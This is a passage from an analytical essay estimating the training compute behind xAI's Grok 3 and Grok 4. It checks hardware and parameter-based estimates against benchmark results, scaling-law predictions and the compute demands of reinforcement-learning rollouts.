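The parameter formula can provide one, because it doesn't use chips, days or MFU. Musk gave one of its inputs, the parameter count, at a Baron Capital investment conference on 14 November 2025. According to a transcript published by The Singju Post, he said that "Grok 3 and 4 are based on a 3 trillion parameter model" while discussing the 6 trillion parameters planned for Grok 5. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* also reported that Grok 5 would be twice the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4.

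Musk gave the round figure of 3 trillion parameters in conversation, and he didn't say whether he meant total or active parameters. He almost certainly meant the total. If all 3 trillion were active, Grok 3 would need about 26 times as much arithmetic per token as Grok 2, which would make it extremely expensive to offer to the public. xAI had also used mixture of experts before, in its first model, Grok-1, which it described as having 314 billion parameters, with 25% of them active for each token.

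xAI hasn't disclosed the active share for Grok 3, so this can only be a consistency check. The question is how many tokens each estimate would require, and whether xAI could plausibly have trained on that many. If a quarter of the parameters are active, that is 750 billion, and 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP requires:

3.0 × 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 750 × 10⁹) ≈ 67 trillion tokens

If an eighth of the parameters are active, the same compute corresponds to about 133 trillion training tokens. The table below also includes an active share of 43%, the figure for Grok 2, and a total of 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the low end of the hardware estimate.

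| Training compute (FLOP) | 43% active | 25% active | 12.5% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 13 trillion tokens | 22 trillion | 44 trillion |
| 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 39 trillion tokens | 67 trillion | 133 trillion |
| 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 60 trillion tokens | 102 trillion | 204 trillion |

Most of these token counts are high for the period. Some developers disclosed the size of both the model and its training data, and Epoch AI calculated compute from the two, so we can work back from its compute figures to the number of tokens. That gives about 9 trillion for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, 15.6 trillion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 18 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B. The leaked figure for GPT-4 is 13 trillion, and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 used 30 trillion. If a quarter of Grok 3's parameters were active, a run of 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have used more than four times as many tokens as Llama 3.1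 405B. Epoch AI's compute figure for Grok 3 would require more than six times as many.

Training on 67 trillion tokens is possible, but it requires some explanation. The formula counts every token the model processes, including repeats, so the total could be 20 trillion different tokens processed a little over three times each. xAI could also have used a lot of synthetic data (text generated by other models), which Buntz mentions as one of the features xAI promoted at the launch. xAI also had posts from X, which its competitors didn't have.

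Training on 67 trillion tokens would be unusual for the total amount of data, but not for the amount relative to the model's size. If a quarter of its parameters were active, the model would have had about 89 tokens per active parameter, compared with 39 for Llama 3.1 405B and about 250 for Qwen-2.5 72B. Developers often train a model on more tokens than would give the lowest loss for the compute, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

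A larger share of active parameters would also be easier to reconcile with the hardware estimates. At Grok 2's share of 43%, the estimate of 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP implies 39 trillion training tokens, which is high but plausible. A share of one eighth is much harder to reconcile, because it implies 133 trillion tokens at 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP and more than 200 trillion at 4.6 × 10²⁶.

Overall, the lower estimate fits the check better than Epoch AI's does, and a figure below both would fit better still. The check can't rule out either estimate while the active share and the amount of repetition remain unknown.

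### What the Grok 2 weights add

Outsiders can calculate Grok 2's active share because xAI has published the model's weights (the values of its parameters) on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *Parameter Scale of Grok-2*, by the Hugging Face user kimjohn, counts 269.5 billion parameters in total and 115.0 billion active. The model uses two of the eight experts in each layer for each token, but more than a quarter of its parameters are active because other parts, such as the attention layers, process every token. The two totals imply that the experts hold about 206 billion parameters and the shared parts about 64 billion.

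The size of the download supports this count. xAI's model card, *Grok 2*, gives it as approximately 500 gigabytes, which is close to two bytes (16 bits) for each of 270 billion parameters, so xAI stored the model in a 16-bit format. This is consistent with BF16 training but doesn't prove it, since developers who train in FP8 usually also keep a more precise copy of the parameters.

Grok 2 has 115 billion active parameters, so training it with the 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates would require about 43 trillion tokens. That is nearly three times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released only weeks before Grok 2. If xAI used fewer tokens, Grok 2's compute was lower than Epoch AI's estimate, and an estimate of Grok 3's compute as ten times Grok 2's should be lower too.

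| Tokens assumed for Grok 2 | Grok 2's compute (FLOP) | Days on 15,000 H100s at 40% MFU | Grok 3 at 10 times (FLOP) | Grok 3 at 15 times (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.6 trillion, as for Llama 3.1 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 30 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 40 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 43 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 58 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |

In the first row, Grok 3 would have only five to eight times the compute of GPT-4. One reason to doubt that row is that 21 days is a very short time to train a company's flagship model if it had 15,000 H100s available. It's also not certain which version of the model these weights belong to, because the model card says only that xAI trained and used it in 2024. If Musk had a larger version in mind, the table doesn't apply to it.

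The parameter counts make xAI's claim that Grok 3 used "10X more compute than Grok 2" look believable. Grok 3 has about 11 times as many total parameters as Grok 2. If the active share stayed the same, ten times the compute would mean training Grok 3 on slightly fewer tokens than Grok 2. If the active share fell to a quarter of the parameters, it would mean about one and a half times as many tokens, and if it fell to an eighth, about three times as many. A developer could easily have chosen any of these. The claim may well be accurate even if outsiders have overestimated Grok 2's compute, but any error in the Grok 2 estimate would make a Grok 3 figure based on the multiple wrong by the same factor.

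Low utilization would explain why compute estimates based on the hardware are higher than those based on token counts. If xAI's MFU was about 14% for both models, 15,000 H100s would need roughly two months to train Grok 2 on 15.6 trillion tokens, and 100,000 H100s would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, still ten times Grok 2's compute. With a quarter of its parameters active, Grok 3 would then have seen about 24 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount. An MFU of 14% would be poor for pretraining, but a later report put xAI's utilization at 11%. The most reasonable single estimate for Grok 3 is still 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on the usual assumption of 40%, but the true figure is more likely to be well below that than well above it.

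## What Grok 3's scores said about larger pretraining

While xAI was training Grok 3, other labs were reportedly having trouble with larger pretraining runs. In November 2024, The Information reported that the basic models behind ChatGPT seemed to be improving more slowly. OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3, according to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*. Soon afterwards, Reuters cited three unnamed sources on delays and disappointing results at major labs (*OpenAI, others seek new path to smarter AI*, 2024).

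Reuters also reported that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and an early advocate of scaling, thought the gains from larger pretraining had plateaued. "Plateaued" was the reporters' paraphrase, as commenters on the essay *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* pointed out. In December, Sutskever told a conference more explicitly that pretraining as we know it "will unquestionably end" (Dastin, 2024). Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had warned about the limits of scaling since 2022, wrote in *CONFIRMED* that language models had reached diminishing returns.

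The AI companies disagreed. *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (Booth, 2024) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who saw no deviation from the scaling laws, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who posted "there is no wall". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more careful. In remarks reproduced by Willison (2024), he called the laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing but wasn't certain. Booth notes that everyone had something at stake, since a slowdown could scare off the big labs' investors, while Sutskever's new company had less computing power than its rivals and would benefit if scale stopped mattering.

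People had only rough expectations for a training run ten times larger than GPT-4's. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Booth that GPT-4 had used about 100 times the compute of GPT-3. On a logarithmic scale, ten times the compute is only half of that jump. Epoch AI's *AI progress is about to speed up*, written shortly after Grok 3 came out, predicted that the new generation would improve on GPT-4 at least as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* repeated an earlier forecast that the next jump would be much smaller than that. One commenter replied that nobody had yet run the decisive experiment, which would require several labs to try and fail with 100,000 H100s. Grok 3 was the first public result from a cluster of that size.

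### The scores with reasoning off

Grok 3 can answer directly or reason first. The reasoning scores also depend on reinforcement learning and test-time compute, so only the scores with reasoning off isolate pretraining at all. Even those include some fine-tuning, which xAI hasn't described. These are the main results in xAI's release post:

| Test | Grok 3 | Grok 3 mini | Gemini 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
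|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 75.4% | 66.2% | 64.7% | 59.1% | 53.6% | 65.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 79.9% | 78.9% | 79.1% | 75.9% | 72.6% | 78.0% |
| SimpleQA | 43.6% | 21.7% | 44.3% | 24.9% | 38.2% | 28.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.0% | 41.5% | 36.0% | 33.1% | 32.3% | 40.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 52.2% | 39.7% | not given | 39.2% | 9.3% | 16.0% |

GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. Each has four options, so random guessing scores about 25% on average. xAI used the "Diamond" subset, which has only 198 questions, so a score of 75% has a margin of error of about six points either way. Grok 3's ten-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

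MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning in many academic subjects, with up to ten options per question. Grok 3 led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by only 1.9 points on this test and the smaller Grok 3 mini by one point.

SimpleQA is a test of short factual questions that a model has to answer from memory. A larger model can store more facts, and Grok 3 scored twice as high as Grok 3 mini. But Grok 3 scored slightly below Gemini 2.0, so xAI's extra compute didn't give it a lead on the test where size should help most.

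Grok 3 led by a wide margin on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students. xAI used only LiveCodeBench problems from October 2024 onwards, so a model is less likely to have seen the answers in training. The AIME scores probably reflect training methods more than scale. Grok 3 mini scored more than four times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, most likely because xAI had trained it on a lot of worked solutions.

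xAI also chose which tests to publish. Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* counted only four language evaluations at the launch event, when comparable releases came with 10 to 20, and thought it very likely that Grok 3 didn't beat its peers in every category. The release post two days later added more tests, including SimpleQA, where Grok 3 came second.

### Votes, independent tests and the 64 attempts

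On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare two anonymous answers to their own prompt and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. An early version of Grok 3 ranked first with a rating of 1402, and Buntz reports that it was the first model to reach 1400. Interconnects put its lead over the next model at about 20 points, which under the standard rating formula means winning about 53% of votes between the two. Interconnects also warned that the Arena favors models that rarely refuse requests. The rating therefore depends partly on style and refusal policy, which have little to do with pretraining compute.

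Epoch AI's *Grok 3* reports an independent test in which the model scored 68% on GPQA Diamond, seven points below xAI's figure. Epoch AI tested the version that xAI released in April 2025, and its prompts may have differed from xAI's, so the gap doesn't show that xAI misreported anything. Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, on which Grok 3 scores 138 and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released on 27 February 2025, scores 136. According to Interconnects, GPT-4.5 is the model that had been called Orion. The two very large models scored nearly the same on the index, although people had described Orion as a disappointment and Grok 3 as a triumph.

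The reasoning results drew the most dispute. xAI reported scores on the 2025 AIME of 93.3% for Grok 3 and 90.8% for Grok 3 mini, using each model's most common answer from 64 attempts. This method helps whenever a model gives the right answer to a problem more often than any particular wrong one. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) gives Grok 3 a score of 77.3% without it. OpenAI objected that xAI's chart left out the 64-attempt score for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, as Inside Telecom's *xAI's Grok 3 Sparks Debate Over AI Benchmarks* recounts. The objection matters for deciding which company had the better reasoning model, but it doesn't affect the scores with reasoning off.

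### Grok 3 against Grok 2

Comparing Grok 3 with Grok 2 isolates the effect of compute better than comparing it with other companies' models, because both come from the same developer. The table uses the scores in xAI's *Grok-2 Beta Release* (2024) and Epoch AI's results for the December 2024 version of Grok 2. Grok 2's Arena rating comes from Wccftech's *Elon Musk Takes Aim At OpenAI*.

| Test | Who reported it | Grok 2 | Grok 3 | Gain |
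|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | xAI | 56.0% | 75.4% | 19.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Epoch AI | 54% | 68% | 14 |
| MMLU-Pro | xAI | 75.5% | 79.9% | 4.4 |
| MMMU (questions about images) | xAI | 66.1% | 73.2% | 7.1 |
| MATH Level 5 (competition problems) | Epoch AI | 64% | 89% | 25 |
| SimpleBench (trick questions) | Epoch AI | 23% | 36% | 13 |
| Chatbot Arena | xAI and Wccftech | 1281 | 1402 | 121 |

These are large gains for six months. The Arena difference would mean that Grok 3 wins about two-thirds of votes against Grok 2, though ratings taken months apart aren't strictly comparable.

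The gains didn't all come from using 10 to 15 times the compute. xAI also changed its data, methods and fine-tuning, and models were improving without training runs ten times larger. Between xAI's two tables, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's GPQA score rose from 59.6% to 65.0%, presumably because Anthropic had updated the model. xAI's models were also improving quickly before Colossus existed. Grok 2 scored 20 points higher than Grok-1.5 on GPQA and almost 25 points higher on MMLU-Pro, though that step may have involved more compute too.

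Epoch AI's estimates of algorithmic progress give a rough idea of how much to subtract. At the high end, better methods and data double the effect of a given amount of compute every five months, which is a factor of 2.3 over the six months between the two releases. Alongside a 10- to 15-fold increase in actual compute, that factor would account for about a quarter of the total improvement on a logarithmic scale. The true share is probably higher because xAI was catching up with methods that other labs already used.

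In a video that Buntz quotes, Musk said that the Grok 3 base model was better than Grok 2 "even without fine-tuning". If so, at least some of the gain came from pretraining. But Musk gave no scores for the base model, which would have shown most directly what the larger run had achieved.

### What the scaling law predicts for a run this large

Grok 3's estimated training compute is 14 to 22 times GPT-4's. With the exponent of about 0.05 from OpenAI's 2020 paper, and everything else equal, the loss should change by these factors:

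14^−0.05 ≈ 0.88 and 22^−0.05 ≈ 0.86

Grok 3's loss on text should therefore be about 12 to 14% lower than that of a model with GPT-4's compute. DeepMind's version of the scaling law predicts that the part of the loss above the irreducible floor shrinks by 33 to 37%. The 100-fold increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 should have cut the whole loss by about 21%. On a logarithmic scale, the increase from GPT-4 to Grok 3 is 57 to 67% as large.

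According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, DeepMind fitted its scaling law on models with at most 16 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. A run at both maximums would take about 5 × 10²² FLOP, one six-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 3. Applying the law to Grok 3 is a long extrapolation, so a real test at this scale would be valuable.

Grok 3's published scores can't provide that test. The loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, and most of those tokens have no bearing on a physics question. How much an improvement in the model raises a score also depends on how many steps the problems require. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model makes a mistake on 5% of the steps in a solution and a larger run reduces this by 12%, to 4.4%. Its score rises from 95% to 95.6% on one-step problems, but from 36% to 41% on problems that need 20 correct steps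 in a row.

Grok 3's scores are compatible with the scaling law, but they would also be compatible with a somewhat better or worse exponent. To distinguish these possibilities, outsiders would need Grok 3's loss on a fixed set of text and the losses of smaller models trained in the same way. xAI has not published any of these losses.

### Two readings of the same model

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Grok 3* was the most enthusiastic, calling the model perhaps the clearest victory so far for the "bitter lesson", the idea that general methods with more computing power eventually beat clever, hand-designed ones. A company less than two years old had built a model as good as those of far more experienced labs, and its most obvious advantage was a huge computing cluster. One Useful Thing's *A new generation of AIs* agreed that the scaling law seemed to have held, since Grok 3 had the highest benchmark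 scores of any base model up to that point.

This argument relies on xAI having done nothing else unusual. The Algorithmic Bridge admitted that it didn't know whether xAI had changed the model's architecture, and accepted that simply making models larger had been yielding diminishing returns. Interconnects, more cautiously, considered Grok 3 reasonable evidence that scaling still improves performance, but thought most of the gain might have come from other techniques.

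Marcus, by contrast, found "no major leap forward" in *Grok 3 Hot Take*, written on the night of the launch, despite 15 times the compute of Grok 2. Two days later, in a longer article, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that pure scaling had failed to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas. Grok 3 still made the same sort of errors as earlier models. For example, it confidently told him about an earthquake in Montana that had never happened.

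Marcus's comparison mixes two baselines. The factor of 15 is relative to Grok 2, but he judged the size of the leap mainly against the best models from other companies. Grok 3 was a big improvement on Grok 2. His point about errors is sound, but the scaling law predicts that a tenfold run will lower the error rate somewhat, not remove errors altogether. Marcus was arguing mostly against people who had promised much more than that.

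In Epoch AI's more precise version of the pessimistic case, Grok 3 had roughly ten times the compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-4 had roughly ten times that of GPT-3.5, yet Grok 3's improvement over Sonnet seemed much smaller than GPT-4's over GPT-3.5. Epoch AI attributed this to xAI using its compute less efficiently than OpenAI or Anthropic. Grok 2 had needed about as much compute as GPT-4 without reaching the frontier, so xAI was already behind when it trained Grok 3. Epoch AI therefore preferred to compare Grok 3 with Grok 2 and concluded that Grok 3 was more good news than bad for scaling, though it conceded that this comparison slightly overstates the effect of scaling.

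The two comparisons give a rough range for the effect of the extra compute. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the better methods, Grok 3's lead over it understates that effect. The gain over Grok 2 overstates it, because xAI's methods improved too. On that assumption, about ten times the compute added between 10 and 19 points by xAI's own GPQA scores, and 2 to 4 points on MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI's lower GPQA score for Grok 3 would reduce the GPQA range considerably.

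Most observers held views between the extremes. In his review *Go Grok Yourself*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought xAI had shown it could execute at scale but was probably doing little else that was special. He had expected less, while others claimed afterwards to have expected exactly this.

### Why the lead was small

Grok 3 was far ahead of its predecessor but only slightly ahead of its rivals. The simplest explanation is that xAI was a young team catching up. It had been training models for less than two years, and it had to learn how to filter data, tune a large run and fine-tune the result, which other labs had practised for longer. Evidence from other models supports this explanation.

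DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 to train, according to Buntz, compared with 216 million H100-hours in the base case for Grok 3. With 77 times the chip time, Grok 3 beat DeepSeek-V3 by 16 points on GPQA and four on MMLU-Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a week after Grok 3, had similar benchmark results, according to One Useful Thing. Anthropic told that blog that the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and didn't count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. Better methods can make up for a lot of compute, but nobody outside xAI can say which of xAI's methods were weaker.

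A shortage of data could be part of the problem. Reuters reported that AI models had already used up all the easily accessible text, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Booth that good data was especially scarce for mathematics and reasoning. If a quarter of Grok 3's parameters are active, its estimated compute implies about 67 trillion training tokens, so xAI would probably have needed to repeat text or generate some of it. Repeated text generally teaches a model less than new text does. If a data shortage kept Grok 3's lead small, the small lead would be a sign of diminishing returns after all, because other labs would run into the same shortage at the same scale. The scores don't show whether a data shortage or ordinary inexperience was responsible.

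Test ceilings only partly explain why Grok 3 didn't show a clearer lead. The leading models scored between 73% and 80% on MMLU-Pro, which left little room for a visible lead. But Grok 3 still got more than half of the SimpleQA questions wrong, and almost two-thirds of those on SimpleBench. GPQA also left room for higher scores, since Epoch AI now lists a best score of 97% on the Diamond questions.

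Grok 3 seems to be at least as large as DeepMind's rule recommends, which is evidence against the last possibility, that xAI gave up some performance by keeping the model small so that it would be affordable to run. Under the rule, four times the compute calls for a model twice as large and twice as much data, so ten times the compute calls for a model about 3.2 times as large. Even if only an eighth of Grok 3's 3 trillion parameters are active, it has 3.3 times as many active parameters as Grok 2, and if a quarter are active, it has 6.5 times as many.

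Grok 3 was expensive to run. Mowshowitz cites an estimate that it cost at least five times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Interconnects compared it to Nvidia's Nemotron 340B, which had outperformed the much smaller Llama 3 70B but gained few users because the improvement wasn't worth the extra cost.

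## xAI's claim that Grok 4 used as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining

For Grok 4, xAI put its extra compute into reinforcement learning instead of another large jump in pretraining. This broke with normal practice more than Grok 3 had. According to Epoch AI, developers had until recently typically used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for all later training. When xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the company suggested that it had used about as much compute for the model's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining.

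### What xAI said

The main written source is xAI's release post, *Grok 4* (2025), which says that xAI used its 200,000-chip cluster to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". According to the post, new infrastructure and algorithms had increased the training's compute efficiency "by 6x", and xAI had collected tasks with checkable answers in many fields besides mathematics and coding. The post also says the run used "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously".

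The post doesn't give a figure in FLOP, chip-hours or days. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, which scores how much the company discloses about its models, gives xAI zero points for training compute, training time, hardware and energy use.

xAI said more at the launch event. The opening slide showed the same amount of pretraining for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, with about as much reinforcement learning on top, but didn't make clear what the amounts measured. Musk said xAI had increased training by an order of magnitude from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and again to Grok 4, so the new model had "100 times more training than Grok 2", as quoted by Buntz (2025), in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI, said the company had used ten times more compute on reinforcement learning than any rival model.

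These claims use four different baselines:

| Statement | Multiple | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Launch slide and release post | about 1 | Grok 4's own pretraining |
| Release post | more than 10 | Earlier reinforcement learning, probably Grok 3's |
| Ba at the launch | 10 | Any rival's reinforcement learning |
| Musk at the launch | 100 | All of Grok 2's training |

Musk's claim that Grok 4 used 100 times Grok 2's training compute can't be true if xAI's slide is right that Grok 4 used as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. If Grok 3's pretraining took ten times Grok 2's compute and Grok 4's pretraining took the same amount, adding an equal amount of reinforcement learning brings Grok 4's total to 20 times Grok 2's compute. To reach 100 times, xAI would have needed about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP of reinforcement learning, which would take 200,000 H100s more than a year even at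 an MFU of 40%.

Musk seems to have multiplied a tenfold increase in pretraining compute between Grok 2 and Grok 3 by a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between Grok 3 and Grok 4, although the two amounts of compute should be added. Another speaker pointed out moments later that there are "two types of training compute", according to *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025), an automatic transcript of the event.

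Some coverage also mixed up the baselines. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that training Grok 4 took over ten times as much processing power as training its predecessor. The Information applied the tenfold increase only to reinforcement learning, which fits the wording of the post better.

The first two claims in the table are compatible, and together they imply that Grok 3's reinforcement learning used about a tenth as much compute as its pretraining. That is about 22 million H100-hours, or six days on 150,000 chips, which fits within the six weeks xAI had between the end of pretraining and the launch of Grok 3. On these figures, total training compute grew only about 1.8-fold from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

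Ba's claim could also be true, but xAI had no way to check it. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* explains that OpenAI had indicated its reasoning model o3 used ten times the training compute of o1, but had not given an amount for either.

The sixfold gain in efficiency makes the tenfold increase harder to interpret. xAI may have meant that its chips performed six times as much useful arithmetic per hour, in which case ten times the FLOP would take only 1.7 times the chip time. Or it may have meant that the model learned six times as much from the same arithmetic, which wouldn't change the FLOP count. If xAI included this second kind of gain in its "order of magnitude", the FLOP count rose by much less than tenfold.

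### How reinforcement learning uses compute

xAI hasn't published its training method, but other developers have described theirs, and the basic procedure is similar. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical setup for mathematics problems.

First, the model attempts a batch of problems. Khatri and colleagues used batches of 48 problems and had the model try each problem 16 times, for a total of 768 attempts, or rollouts, per batch. Each rollout could contain up to about 14,000 tokens, most of them reasoning before the final answer.

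Software then grades every rollout. It can compare the final answer to a math problem with a known solution, or run code against tests. When no mechanical check exists, another language model can do the grading.

Finally, the training program updates the model. It compares the score of each rollout with the other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (score − average score for the problem) ÷ standard deviation of those scores

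Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program changes the parameters to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, with a limit on how much a single update can change. The chips that generate rollouts then receive the new parameters, and the next round begins.

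If all 16 attempts are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, even though generating them used compute. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves some of the time, and these become harder to find as the model improves. At the launch, one of xAI's researchers called this a data bottleneck. A problem had to be challenging and come with a reliable signal of whether the answer was right.

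Reinforcement learning uses a similar amount of compute per token to pretraining. According to *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026), generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes another 6, for a total of 8, compared with 6 in pretraining. Some methods also run each rollout through an older copy of the model to keep the new one from drifting too far. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2 more FLOP per active parameter for this step, for a total of 10.

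Compute figures for reinforcement learning don't all include the same operations. *Planner-R1* (2025) reports FLOP only for the updates, because the training software doesn't measure generation. A developer that counted this way would report a quarter less compute for the same run.

### Why generating tokens wastes arithmetic

In pretraining, the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. It reads a parameter from memory and uses it for all of them. A model writing a rollout has to finish each token before starting the next, because each token depends on the ones before it.

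When an H100 generates one rollout at a time in BF16, it reads two bytes per parameter for each token and performs two operations with them, or one operation per byte. It can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, which limits it to about 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.3% of its peak.

The remedy is to generate many rollouts at the same time, so that the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. With about 300 rollouts, the arithmetic would take as long as the reading. A mixture-of-experts model needs more rollouts, because each expert handles only some of them.

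Memory limits how far this can go. For each rollout, the chip has to store intermediate results for every earlier token and reread them to generate each new one. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the rollout's length, and different rollouts mostly can't share it. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies the repeated loading of parameters and caches as the main limit on generation speed.

Grok 4's size makes the problem worse. In a 16-bit format, 3 trillion parameters take 6 trillion bytes, while a server with eight H100s has about 640 billion bytes of fast memory. A single copy of the model would have to be spread over about ten servers, or five in FP8, without counting the memory needed for caches. The servers would have to exchange data for every token.

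Chips also lose time because some rollouts are much longer than others. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollPacker*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 32 H800s and found that three-quarters of its answers had fewer than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached 16,000. Chips that had finished their short answers sat idle until the last long one was done. Gao and colleagues measured how long each stage took:

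| Task | Generating rollouts | Grading | Updating the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 72% | 5% | 23% |
| Programming | 66% | 13% | 21% |
| Answers graded by another model | 71% | 7% | 22% |

Generation accounts for only a quarter of the arithmetic (2 of the 8 FLOP per parameter) but about 70% of the time. *NgramRL* (2026) reports a similar share, so the problem persists. These figures imply that a full round of reinforcement learning performed about 30% as much useful arithmetic per second as the update stage alone. Because updating a model is much like pretraining, 30% is a rough measurement of reinforcement learning's efficiency relative to pretraining.

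Developers can reduce the waste. Gao and colleagues moved the problems with long answers into separate rounds. This alone made training about 1.5 times as fast in a test on programming tasks. Their full system also grades answers and starts on updates while other rollouts are still running, and it trained models 2.0 to 2.6 times as fast as a widely used system. Khatri and colleagues keep some chips generating rollouts while others update the model, and send the generating chips new parameters in the middle of a rollout. Part of each rollout then comes from a slightly outdated model, which Gao and colleagues warn can reduce accuracy. xAI's sixfold gain may have come partly from methods like these.

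### Equal FLOP or equal chip time

"Pretraining scale" can therefore mean at least two very different amounts of compute. Grok 3's pretraining took roughly 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the base case, which assumes 100,000 H100s running for 90 days (216 million H100-hours). The slide showed Grok 4's pretraining at the same level.

If xAI meant equal FLOP, the total is simple:

3.1 × 10²⁶ + 3.1 × 10²⁶ = 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

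If xAI meant equal chip time, the reinforcement learning also took 216 million H100-hours, but at a lower MFU. Suppose the MFU was a fifth of the 40% assumed for pretraining, or 8%:

216 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.08 ≈ 0.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The total is then 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. So xAI's claim can mean that Grok 4 used either twice as much compute as Grok 3's pretraining or only 20% more.

"Scale" could also refer to the number of chips, which would make the claim weaker. xAI could have run reinforcement learning on as many chips as it used for pretraining, but for less time. The release post is consistent with this reading, but the slide compares amounts of compute, which makes it less likely.

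The time available fits equal chip time better than equal FLOP. Using 216 million H100-hours would take 45 days on 200,000 chips. Performing 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the same chips at an MFU of 8% would take 225 days, but only 185 days passed between the end of Grok 3's pretraining and the release of Grok 4. Equal FLOP would have been possible at a higher MFU, about 13% if xAI had devoted the whole cluster to reinforcement learning between the launches of Grok 3 and Grok 4.

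xAI may have had less time than that. Musk said at the launch that Grok 4 was based on version six of the company's foundation model. It isn't clear whether this was Grok 3's pretrained model or a new one of the same size. A new pretraining run of 216 million H100-hours would have occupied the full cluster for another 45 days.

The number of problems required also suggests that xAI meant equal chip time rather than equal FLOP. If a quarter of Grok 4's 3 trillion parameters are active, each rollout token takes 8 × 750 billion, or 6 × 10¹² FLOP. Matching pretraining's chip time would then take about 10 trillion tokens, and matching its FLOP about 52 trillion. At an average of 10,000 tokens per rollout and 16 attempts per problem, xAI would have needed about 64 million problems in the first case and over 320 million in the second, counting repeats. The lower number is easier to believe because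 xAI was complaining about a shortage of hard problems.

Chip time is also a common way to measure reinforcement learning compute. Khatri and colleagues report all their experiments in GPU-hours. A company knows how many chips it assigned to a job and for how long, while counting FLOP takes extra work. xAI most likely meant that it had used about the same amount of chip time on each stage.

### Guessing the ratio from API prices

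The assumption that reinforcement learning runs at a fifth of pretraining's utilization comes from an argument about prices that circulated online after Grok 4's launch. xAI charged developers $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The model processes input tokens in parallel, as in pretraining, and generates output tokens one at a time, as in a rollout. Each token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter in either case. If xAI's prices are proportional to chip time, an output token takes five times as much chip time as an input token for the same arithmetic, so generation runs at a fifth of the utilization.

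Prices depend on more than chip time, which weakens this argument. Two months later, xAI released a cheaper model, Grok 4 Fast, at $0.20 for input and $0.50 for output (Willison, 2025). Its output price was 2.5 times its input price, compared with 5 times for Grok 4. Grok 4 Fast is a different model and may be easier to run, but nobody outside xAI can tell how much of the change is due to costs and how much to marketing. Many other developers also charge five times as much for output as for input, although their models and chips differ, so Grok 4's ratio could be an industry habit.

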